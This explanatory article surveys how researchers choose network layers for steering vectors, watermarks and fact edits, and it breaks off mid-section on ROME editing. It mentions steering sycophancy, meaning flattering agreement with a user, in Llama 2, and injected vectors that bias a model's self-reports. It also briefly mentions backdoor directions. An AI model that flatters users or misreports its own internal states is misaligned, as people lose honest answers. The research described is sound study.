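# Choosing which layer of a pretrained neural network to intervene in

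## What is being chosen, and by what standards

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a stack of processing units called layers. Each layer does arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A pretrained network has already gone through the main and most expensive round of training, on a large body of text or images, and other people can use it as it is or adapt it. Some want to change it internally, perhaps to embed a hidden mark that identifies the owner, correct a fact, remove dangerous knowledge, or make its answers less flattering. Any such change has to be made at some layer. Small image models have 12 layers, and the language model GPT-3 has 96. The choice matters because the same kind of change can have a strong effect at one layer and none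 at another.

### How a transformer passes information along

Most of the research on this choice concerns transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models. A text transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers then revise these vectors one after another. If h_l stands for the vector after layer l, the update is

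h_l = h_(l−1) + block_l(h_(l−1))

Here block_l stands for everything that layer l computes, and h_0 is the vector that enters the first layer. The plus sign means that each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the vector after layer 20 is the original vector plus twenty corrections. Researchers call the vector that a layer passes on for a given input a hidden representation, and the running sum the residual stream.

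*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the stream itself does no processing. What a layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper reports hints that some components do this by reading a signal and writing its negative.

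Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. After the last layer, a language model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

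Image models can work in nearly the same way. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token collects information about the whole picture, and the model classifies the picture from that token's final vector. The Base model has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the Large model has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Layer 12 is therefore the last layer of Base but the middle of Large, so comparisons between models need normalized depth, a layer's position as a fraction from 0 to 1.

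In a transformer, information moves between image patches or words only through attention, so a change to one patch or word stays at that position until a later layer's attention carries it elsewhere. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026), a small 12-block Vision Transformer trained with attention reached 78.2% accuracy on a 100-class image task, and one trained without it reached 69.2%.

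### Three ways to intervene

An intervention is a deliberate change to a hidden representation or to a layer's weights. The lightest kind acts only while the network is running. A researcher picks a layer and a direction v, and replaces the hidden representation h with

h' = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a reverses the direction. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. A direction that changes the model's behaviour in this way is called a steering vector.

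The most common recipe for a steering vector, according to *DISCO* (2025), is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied it to behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They took multiple-choice questions and made two prompts from each, identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter stood for the sycophantic answer and the other for its opposite. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the hidden representation at the answer letter, and averaged the differences over all the questions, which comes to the same thing as

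v = (mean of h over the sycophantic prompts) − (mean of h over the opposite prompts)

If a representation had only two numbers, and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector v would be their difference, (2, 0). Subtracting removes whatever the groups share, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves what separates them. Llama 2 7B praised a user's plan to eat only dessert when v was added at layer 13, at twice its length, and advised against the plan when v was subtracted. An earlier method used a single pair of prompts, but Panickssery and colleagues argue that hundreds of pairs give a less noisy direction. The vector is specific to the layer where the researcher recorded it, so moving to another layer normally means computing a new one.

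A researcher can also change the weights of block_l itself, so that the layer writes a different correction whenever a relevant input arrives. Nothing needs to be added at run time, and every copy of the edited model includes the change. The two approaches can share tools. Karayalçin (2026) notes in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that directions found from contrasting examples can also guide weight changes.

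A developer can also add a signal through training. The developer specifies what the hidden representation at the chosen layer should contain, such as an ownership mark in an image model, and trains the network until it does. Training determines the weights, and may change those in earlier layers too.

### Reading a layer without changing it

Researchers often look for a promising layer by measuring what each layer's representations contain. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's hidden representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points, because training a probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio put probes at 16 points in ResNet-50, an image network whose layers add corrections to a running sum. The probes' error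 rate was 94% at the first point and 31% at the last.

A later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than its input did. The error falls because the network rearranges the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A good probe score therefore means that a property is easy to read off at that layer, but it does not show whether the network uses the property there.

The logit lens asks something closer to the output. It applies the model's final step to an intermediate representation, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

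logits at layer l = unembedding × normalize(h_l)

The logit lens scores each word in the vocabulary against a layer's representation, and the highest score shows which word the representation already favours. The lens needs no training, and can be applied at any layer because the vectors have the same number of dimensions throughout. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) ran it on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, for tasks such as simple sums and naming a country from its capital. The right answer never ranked first in layers 0 to 15, then emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24. The lens is less reliable on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable words for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, whereas a version with a learned correction did.

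Probe accuracy alone can be a poor guide to which layer to intervene in. In Billa's experiments, a trained probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did not change the target word's probability.

### Why the position of a change matters

A change made in an early layer passes through many later layers, which may use it, amplify it or undo it. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and tracked the deviation through the rest of the network. When the noise was scaled to 1% of the representation's size, deviations from early layers mostly grew in relative terms, while those from middle and late layers mostly shrank and the representation turned back toward its original direction. When they cut the noise to 0.01%,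 the deviation grew from every injection layer they show. They attribute the difference to tiny disturbances multiplying from layer to layer, while larger ones engage normalization and other nonlinear steps that pull the representation back.

There are three reasons not to turn this into a rule about depth. Layers only a few positions apart sometimes differed substantially. The measures are relative to the size of the residual stream, which grows with depth, so some of the apparent recovery may come from later layers adding similar corrections to both versions without removing any of the noise. Finally, unlike random noise, which has no target, a steering vector may point along a direction that later layers use.

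In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept vector to one of ten sentences in the input of Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they added it at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance. In a version with five sentences and the vector again at layer 2, the logit lens showed the correct answer leading in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. This suggests that the network needs many layers to turn the change into an answer, and that a late change leaves too few. The component along the injected direction also decayed exponentially, so a change can fade before the network uses it.

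Changes at late layers work for some purposes. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B's output from "London" toward "Paris" by adding a vector at layer 22, while the same method at layer 13 had no effect. A plausible explanation is that favouring one word over another takes little further computation, whereas comparing ten sentences takes a lot.

The position within the input can also rule out a layer. In models that accept both images and text, the image enters as extra tokens that pass through the same layers as the text tokens. *Line of Sight* (2025) blanked out all the image tokens, one layer at a time. Doing this at early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to their coherence. The needed information seems to have moved to the text tokens by then, so changing an image token would probably have little effect.

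### Three criteria

The first criterion is how reliably the intended signal or effect appears. For an embedded mark, detection reliability is the share of marked models in which a test finds the mark, at a fixed rate of false alarms on unmarked models. The false-alarm rate has to be fixed because a test that flags every model would otherwise score 100%. Hahami and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked a model whether it had noticed an injected vector. It appeared to be right 97.3% of the time at layer 0, but the same injection pushed it toward "yes" just as strongly on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

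For a behaviour, the corresponding measure is the size of the effect, such as the change in the probability of a target answer. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) instead vary the vector's strength a from −1.5 to 1.5, measure how strongly the model favours the desired answer at each step, and use the slope of a straight line fitted to the results. A steep line means that the vector gives graded control.

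The second criterion is distortion, the unintended change that comes along with the intended one. Inside the network, Jing and colleagues measure it as a relative distance between the original representation h and the altered one h':

relative distance = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. The added cosine distance, 1 − cos(h', h), measures only changes in direction, not changes in length.

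Distortion of the output calls for a comparison of probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If P(x) is the original model's probability for word x and Q(x) the altered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

with the sum running over all words. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. The choice of prompts matters here, because on the target prompts the output is supposed to change. Billa therefore computes KL on 50 unrelated prompts.

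Neither distance nor KL directly measures whether longer texts still make sense, so many experiments also score fluency or general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues found that large values of *a* degraded the writing. Scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, changed little at the strengths they tested.

The third criterion is persistence, meaning how much of the signal or effect remains after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The natural way to measure it is to compare scores on the same test before and after fine-tuning. If a test finds a mark in 98 of 100 models before fine-tuning and in 49 afterwards, the detection rate has halved. A fair test also requires fine-tuning an unaltered copy, because fine-tuning may change the score even without the intervention.

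Fine-tuning can remove some parts of a network entirely. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tune a Vision Transformer, they replace its final classification head with a new one initialized to zeros, so any signal stored only in the old head is lost. A steering vector is not stored in the weights, so the test is whether it still has the same effect on the fine-tuned model.

### The basic layer sweep

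A layer sweep repeats the same intervention at each candidate layer and compares the scores. In outline:

1. Choose the intervention, the tests and the candidate layers, and set a limit on acceptable distortion.
2. Divide the examples into one set for building the intervention, one for comparing layers and one for a final check.
3. Score the unaltered model.
4. At each candidate layer, build the intervention afresh and apply it to a clean copy of the model, at a comparable strength.
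5. Record the effect and the distortion, then fine-tune the altered copy and score it again if persistence matters.
6. Drop the layers that exceed the distortion limit and keep the one that does best on the criterion that matters most.
7. Score that layer once more on the examples held back for the final check.

*PERSONA* (2026) steered ten personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Layer 20 had the highest average score, 71.4 out of 100, and was best for eight of the ten traits. The sweep tested only every fifth layer, so it locates a good region, but layer 18 or 22 might have scored higher.

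"Comparable strength" in step 4 is hard to achieve because representations get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes a larger relative change in early layers than in later ones. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) scales the added vector to the average length of the representations at that layer, so that the same a produces the same relative change at every layer. Another approach tunes the strength separately for each layer. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tries strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, keeps the combination with the strongest trait among those with an average coherence score of at least 75, and then refines the strength in steps of 0.1. However, each first-round combination gets only five test questions, so chance alone could decide between two similar layers.

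## Marking an image model so that its copies can be recognised

Training a large image model is expensive, and some owners release the weights under a licence that forbids passing them on. If a copy turns up elsewhere, perhaps after fine-tuning for a new task, the owner needs a way to show where it came from. One way is to change the model's weights before release so that they carry a hidden signal, called a watermark. In *ActiveMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2025) watermarked two widely used Vision Transformers: CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on pictures alone. In CLIP, they tried a dozen positions for the watermark and chose among them based on the results.

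CLIP and DINOv2 turn a picture into a vector called an embedding. Other developers build on that embedding, for example to classify pictures or to label every pixel (segmentation). A useful mark therefore has to survive changes to both the task and the weights.

### Writing and reading the message

The method divides the network f at a chosen block:

f(x) = q(p(x))

Here x is an image, p is the network up to and including the chosen block, and q is everything after it. Training leaves p frozen and changes q. A small extra network, the encoder e, puts a message into the hidden representation, and another, the decoder d, recovers it from the embedding.

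Chistyakova and Pautov took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and gave each one a random message m of 32 bits. Each picture then goes through four steps:

1. The front computes the hidden representation p(x).
2. The encoder receives the first channel of p(x) together with the message, and returns a replacement for that channel. (A channel normally means one coordinate followed across all the patch vectors.)
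3. The altered representation continues through the rear, which produces the embedding.
4. The decoder turns the embedding into 32 numbers. Those of at least 1/2 count as 1 and the others as 0, which gives the recovered message m'.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the rear together to make this loss small:

L = ‖u − ũ‖₂ + λ · ‖m − m'‖₁

The vector u is the original model's embedding of the picture, and ũ is the marked model's. The first term penalises distortion, and the second penalises wrong bits. The number λ sets how much distortion the training allows for one more correct bit.

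To check a suspect model, the owner repeats the four steps on it, writing the same messages in at the same block. A marked model's weights are trained to carry whatever the encoder writes at that block through to the output in a form the decoder can read, but they don't store a list of messages. An unrelated model lacks this training, so its output should decode to noise. The check requires access to the suspect model's internals, so an owner who can only send pictures to an online service can't run it.

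### How many wrong bits to allow

Fine-tuning will probably corrupt a few bits, so the owner sets a threshold τ, the largest number of wrong bits that still counts as a match. If an unrelated model gets each of n bits right with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of a false match on one picture is

P(at most τ wrong) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − r)^j · r^(n−j), summed over j = 0 to τ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits are wrong. If r = 1/2, all 2^32 possible messages are equally likely, and it is enough to count those with five or fewer errors:

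1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 + 201,376 = 242,825

Dividing by 2^32 gives a false-match rate of about 6 in 100,000. Allowing a sixth wrong bit would raise it to about 27 in 100,000. Chistyakova and Pautov recommend setting a limit on the false-match rate and choosing the largest threshold that keeps the rate below that limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the threshold would be five wrong bits, the value they use in their error analysis.

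The chance of a false match is sensitive to r. If the decoder got 60% of an unrelated model's bits right, that chance would be about 0.28%, some fifty times higher than at 50%. The paper therefore proposes estimating the match rates from samples of related and unrelated models instead of assuming that the decoder gets half of an unrelated model's bits right.

Whether a model is judged to be a copy depends on its detection rate, the share of the 1,000 pictures that pass. Chistyakova and Pautov give two cut-offs. They calculate that a true copy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing on fewer than 750 pictures, and that an unrelated model has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of passing on more than 600.

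That calculation uses the probability that a single bit matches, but it should use the probability that a whole picture passes, which can be very different. If a fine-tuned copy still gets 80% of its bits right, only about 36% of its pictures have five or fewer errors, so the guarantee for true copies is weaker than the paper states. For unrelated models, the cut-off is stricter than necessary, since chance would produce a match on about 0.06 pictures in 1,000.

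### Massive activations

The choice of block started from an earlier finding about transformers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few of the numbers in a hidden representation, called activations, are enormous. The paper counts an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its representation. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That model's massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

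The network depends heavily on these large activations. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the four to their averages over many inputs, accuracy was 68.94%. The activations have to be large but don't have to vary with the input, so Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as biases, which are constants the network adds to its calculations.

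They also found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in MAE, an image model trained to fill in hidden patches. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the effect in a 12-layer version of CLIP to fewer than ten neurons (individual units of an MLP). In that model, patches with very large values appear after the MLP of layer 6, mostly in plain background, and the token that summarises the picture then attends heavily to them. Jiang and colleagues could move the large values to any patch by copying those neurons' activity to it.

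Chistyakova and Pautov looked for where this starts by running 100 pictures through each model. At every block, they averaged the five largest activation magnitudes for each picture, then averaged across pictures. This average rises sharply at block 12 of CLIP and block 18 of DINOv2. Sun and colleagues put the onset in CLIP at layer 13, but the difference may only reflect whether layers are counted from zero or one.

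Chistyakova and Pautov expected the onset to suit a watermark because massive activations occur for most pictures and strongly affect all later blocks. They reasoned that a mark written there should have a large effect on the output. This inference is weak, however, because massive activations occupy a few fixed coordinates, while the encoder writes into the first channel, and nothing in the method ensures that these coincide. An activation that hardly changes between pictures also can't carry a different message for each one. The onset might still be a good place to write the mark, but that needs to be tested.

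### The sweep in CLIP

Chistyakova and Pautov moved the dividing line through CLIP's 24 blocks, marked the model at each position, and then fine-tuned the marked models for segmentation. The published results leave out blocks 3 to 9 and 16 to 20. The second column below is derived from the position of the line, and the other figures come from their results.

| Last frozen block | Later blocks trained | Pictures with no wrong bits, before fine-tuning | Average wrong bits out of 32 | Pictures with at most 4 wrong bits, after fine-tuning |
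|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0.000 | 15.959 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.000 | 16.033 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.000 | 14.382 | 0.000 |
| 11 | 13 | 0.000 | 11.255 | 0.000 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.938 | 0.143 | 0.983 |
| 13 | 11 | 0.960 | 0.607 | 0.980 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.483 | 1.766 | 0.610 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.940 | 0.885 | 0.810 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.939 | 0.328 | 0.945 |
| 22 | 2 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.864 |
| 23 | 1 | 0.569 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
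| 24 | 0 | 0.000 | 15.905 | 0.000 |

At blocks 1, 2 and 24, the decoder did no better than guessing, which gets 16 of the 32 bits wrong on average. At block 11 it did a little better than guessing but never recovered a whole message. At block 12 it recovered 93.8% of the messages without an error. That share was about the same at block 13, fell to 48.3% at block 14, and was above 93% at blocks 15, 21 and 22.

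The average error tells more when combined with the share of perfect messages. At block 13, 4% of the pictures account for the whole average of 0.607 wrong bits, which works out at about 15 wrong bits for each of those pictures. Their messages are effectively lost. At block 12 the same division gives a little over two wrong bits per failed picture, so a threshold of four would rescue many of them. (This assumes that the average comes from the model before fine-tuning, as the order of the columns suggests.)

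Chistyakova and Pautov chose block 12 as the best balance of accuracy and robustness. It has the lowest average error and the highest detection rate after fine-tuning, although its detection lead over block 13 is three pictures in 1,000, which chance could easily produce. The results partly support their prediction about the onset, since every block before the onset with published results failed. But blocks 21 and 22, far beyond the onset, also work, so the results support "at or after the onset" better than "at the onset".

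### Limits of the sweep

Moving the dividing line changes both where the message goes in and how much of the network training can adjust. Only two blocks remain to adapt after block 22, and none after block 24. The failure at block 24 is weak evidence about whether that block's representation could hold a mark, because no later block can spread the message from one channel to the rest of the embedding.

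The early failures can't be due to having too few trainable layers, because a line after block 11 leaves one more block trainable than a line after block 12. In principle, the residual stream could carry a message written after block 11 past block 12, but training apparently didn't reach such a solution. A different learning rate or a longer run might have reached one. The table also gives only one figure for each block, with no range over repeated runs.

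The table also doesn't report distortion. The loss allows training to get more bits correct by changing the embedding. Even with the same λ at every block, block 12 may have needed a larger or smaller change than block 22, so an owner who cares about the model's usefulness can't tell which of the successful blocks needed the smallest change.

It is also hard to tell from the table how well the mark survives fine-tuning, because a mark counts as detected before fine-tuning only if no bits are wrong, whereas up to four can be wrong afterwards. The rise from 0.938 to 0.983 at block 12 therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning strengthened the mark.

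The published sweep covers one model and one fine-tuning task. A second sweep, in DINOv2, would be especially informative because its massive activations start later. If where they start matters, marks written at blocks 12 to 17 should fail. If the mark only needs to be written somewhere past the middle of the network, many of them should work. MAE would be another test, since the large version that Sun and colleagues examined has no massive activations.

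### Detection after fine-tuning and pruning

For the main comparison, Chistyakova and Pautov took a marked DINOv2 and either fine-tuned all its weights for 10 passes through the new training data or pruned it by setting the smallest 20% or 40% of its weights to zero. The baselines, ADV-TRA and IPGuard, are fingerprinting methods, which try to recognise a model by its existing behaviour without changing its weights. Both come from work on classifiers, so Chistyakova and Pautov added a classification layer to DINOv2 for the comparison. The figures are average detection rates.

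| Model tested | ActiveMark | ADV-TRA | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, constant learning rate | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0.200 |
| Classification, linearly falling rate | 0.842 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| Classification, cosine schedule | 0.998 | 0.123 | 0.000 |
| Segmentation | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| 40% of weights pruned | 0.495 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
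| Unrelated: DINOv2 with registers | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Unrelated: CLIP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

ActiveMark persists much better than the baselines under fine-tuning. Some of that advantage may come from fine-tuning models to produce segmentation maps, which provide little information to a method that relies on class decisions. The cause of the lower rate of 0.842 is also hard to determine, because that run differed from the other two classification runs in both its learning-rate schedule and its data. It used pictures of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, while the other two used product photographs.

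Heavy pruning is the clear weak point. Only 495 of the 1,000 pictures passed (a rate of 0.495), which is below the paper's cut-off of 600, so the owner would treat this copy as an unrelated model.

The false-alarm figures are good but cover only two models, which other developers trained separately. A fine-tuned, unmarked copy of the same DINOv2 would be a harder test, because it is the unmarked model most likely to resemble the marked one.

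Cost also favours ActiveMark. Embedding took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor, against roughly 28 hours for ADV-TRA and 31 hours for IPGuard.

### Training the whole model instead

The same authors later dropped the choice of block. In their next method, described by Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, the encoder combines the message with the picture itself, and training adjusts the entire model. For each picture they make K copies with different random noise and train the decoder to recover the message from all of them:

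L = ‖f(x) − f̃(x)‖₂ + (λ / K) · Σ ‖m − m'_j‖₂

Here f̃ is the marked model and m'_j is the message recovered from noisy copy j. A picture passes if the number of wrong bits, averaged over its copies, is at most τ. The noise should favour a mark that doesn't depend on the exact values inside the network, which fine-tuning will change.

On DINOv2, RandMark's detection rate was 0.870 after classification, 0.750 after segmentation and 1.000 after pruning, even at 40%. ActiveMark did clearly better after segmentation, at 0.990, but clearly worse after heavy pruning. The classification figures are difficult to compare because, according to RandMark's paper, its run used product photographs, yet the baseline scores printed beside the result are identical to those from ActiveMark's run on cats and dogs, where ActiveMark scored 0.842.

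These results show that a mark can persist without anyone choosing an internal block for it. They don't isolate the value of choosing one, because the two methods also differ in where the message enters, in their use of noise and in how much of the network they train.

RandMark also reports both mark recovery and task performance for CLIP. After five passes of fine-tuning for segmentation, the decoder recovered the mark at a rate of 0.97, and the model's segmentation score was 0.55. A competing watermark based on random smoothing of the weights had a recovery rate of 0.00 and a segmentation score of 0.46. The comparison doesn't include an unmarked CLIP, so it shows that RandMark distorts the model less than its competitor does, but not how much RandMark distorts it.

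Two 2022 papers marked pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn inputs into embeddings for later use. *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a mark that carries over to any model built on the encoder. *SSL-WM* (2022) trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to all inputs carrying a secret pattern, whatever kind of data they come from. A classifier built on that encoder then tends to give those inputs the same label, so the owner can check for the mark using only the classifier's answers. Because of this earlier work, Chistyakova and Pautov's description of ActiveMark as, to their knowledge, the first watermark for visual foundation models holds only on a narrow definition.

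### Depth in other watermarks

Two studies of language models help answer questions that the CLIP sweep leaves open. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) marked mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They trained one expert in each of three layers to favour a secret list of words, so text from a stolen copy contains more of those words than expected by chance.

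They drew the three layers from different parts of the network and kept the other settings fixed. The table gives the share of marked texts they detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaged over three runs. Distortion is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model.

| Layers used | OLMoE: detected | OLMoE: perplexity | DeepSeek: detected | DeepSeek: perplexity |
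|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2.8% | +9.1% | 4.8% | +6.5% |
| Second half | 93.5% | +22.0% | 90.0% | +22.6% |
| Last quarter | 94.2% | +19.8% | 91.3% | +20.8% |

Marking the early layers distorts the text least, but only because those layers learned almost nothing. Tokens reached the marked experts about as often there as in later layers. In preliminary experiments, te Lintelo and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the length of training and the size of the weight change, and found no setting that gave a usable mark in the early or middle layers. Poor training settings alone are therefore less likely to explain the early failures, at least for marks of this type. The last quarter of the layers does slightly better than the second half on both measures, but the team preferred the second half as the default because in OLMoE it gives a thief twice as many experts to search.

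The layer at which the owner reads the mark also matters. In *SEAL*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) used 64 facts already stored in a language model, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, they edited the weights so that the hidden representation of the subject, here "Paris", pointed in one of two secret directions, which stood for 0 and 1. The edit also had to preserve the model's answer. They compared marks at layers 5, 15 and 30.

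When they read the hidden representation directly, they recovered all 64 bits from every one of these layers, both before and after fine-tuning. When they had only the model's output scores, depth made a large difference:

| Marked layer | Wrong bits before fine-tuning | Wrong bits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.9% | 48.4% |
| 15 | 14.1% | 32.8% |
| 30 | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| 5, 15 and 30 together | 0.0% | 1.6% |

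Guessing would get 50% wrong, so after fine-tuning the mark at layer 5 could not be read from the output, though it was still intact inside the model. The fine-tuning comparison puts layer 5 at some disadvantage, because Dai and colleagues assume by default that the attacker changes layers 5 to 10, but the ranking was the same before fine-tuning.

ActiveMark's decoder also reads the output, which gives a simpler explanation for the failures at CLIP's early blocks. The message may have been present just after the point where it was written, then become unreadable before it reached the embedding. A decoder placed a block or two after the dividing line could test this.

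A mark can also be read directly from a model's weights, without running the model. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) put their mark into the averaged filters of one convolutional layer, a type of layer that slides small filters across a picture. To recover each bit, they multiply these averaged weights by a secret set of numbers, add up the results and check the sign. The mark remained intact after they pruned 65% of the parameters. They also considered the fully connected layers near the output, but focused on convolutional layers because fine-tuning often discards the fully connected ones.

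A mark meant to survive fine-tuning can be placed as early as the input. *VertMark* (2026) marks language models in the word-embedding table, which supplies a vector for each word before the first layer, on the grounds that fine-tuning mostly changes deeper layers. It replaces the vector of a trigger word with a slightly altered version of another word's vector. This may avoid the problem that early marks had in the other studies, because the later layers can already process a vector that resembles an ordinary word's. In ActiveMark, by contrast, the encoder writes a pattern that is new to every block, so the model has to be trained to carry it all the way to the output.

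## Rewriting a fact: is the layer that stores it the layer to edit?

Unlike a new watermark, a fact that needs correcting is already stored somewhere in the model. But in 2023, researchers tested edits one fact at a time and found that knowing where a model seemed to store a fact was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. The developers of ROME and MEMIT, two well-known editing methods, had chosen which layers to edit by looking for where facts were stored. To make a language model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is, for example, this approach would find the layer that stores "Seattle" and change its weights.

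### Causal tracing on one sentence

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the representations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the hidden representation at every token and layer.
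2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. This blurs the subject, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher blurs the subject again but overwrites the representation at one token and one layer with its clean copy. The later layers then continue as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored representation carried enough information to produce the answer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

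tracing effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single representation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve information about a subject and add it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

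A single MLP adds little to the running sum, so researchers who trace MLPs usually restore the outputs of five or ten adjacent layers at once. Even a sharp peak in the plot therefore corresponds to a range of layers.

### Editing one layer, or several

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix, W, in the MLP of one layer. It treats W as a lookup table, in which a key vector k stands for the subject and the product Wk is the value stored for it. An edit has three steps:

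1. Average the MLP's internal activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over about 50 short texts. This average is the key k.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs v at that token. A penalty keeps the model's general description of the Space Needle close to the original.
3. Change W so that it returns v for the key k:

W' = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

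The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W' by k cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v. For another subject with key k', the edit moves the output by the same vector as for k, multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk' / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. The other subject is unaffected if this ratio is zero, but receives 30% of the change if it is 0.3, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

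The search in the second step only has to find a vector that makes the remaining layers output "Paris", so the old fact doesn't have to be stored at the chosen layer.

Meng and colleagues also used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL at different layers. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalized best to reworded prompts when made at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. The researchers took this agreement as confirmation that the tracing peak marks where the model stores facts.

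MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) traced the 28-layer GPT-J and found that the MLPs' contribution to recall faded after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the representation that layer 8 would need to have. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. This divides the change roughly equally and keeps each layer's weight changes small. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the same facts were edited one after another with ROME.

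### Testing 652 facts one at a time

Both sets of layers came from averages over many facts. Averages can agree even if tracing is uninformative about individual facts, so Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. CounterFact pairs each fact with a false answer to insert. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

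They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. If p is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and p' its probability afterwards, the scores are

rewrite score = (p' − p) / (1 − p), on the edited prompt

paraphrase score = (p' − p) / (1 − p), averaged over reworded prompts

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p' − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|), on a prompt about a similar subject

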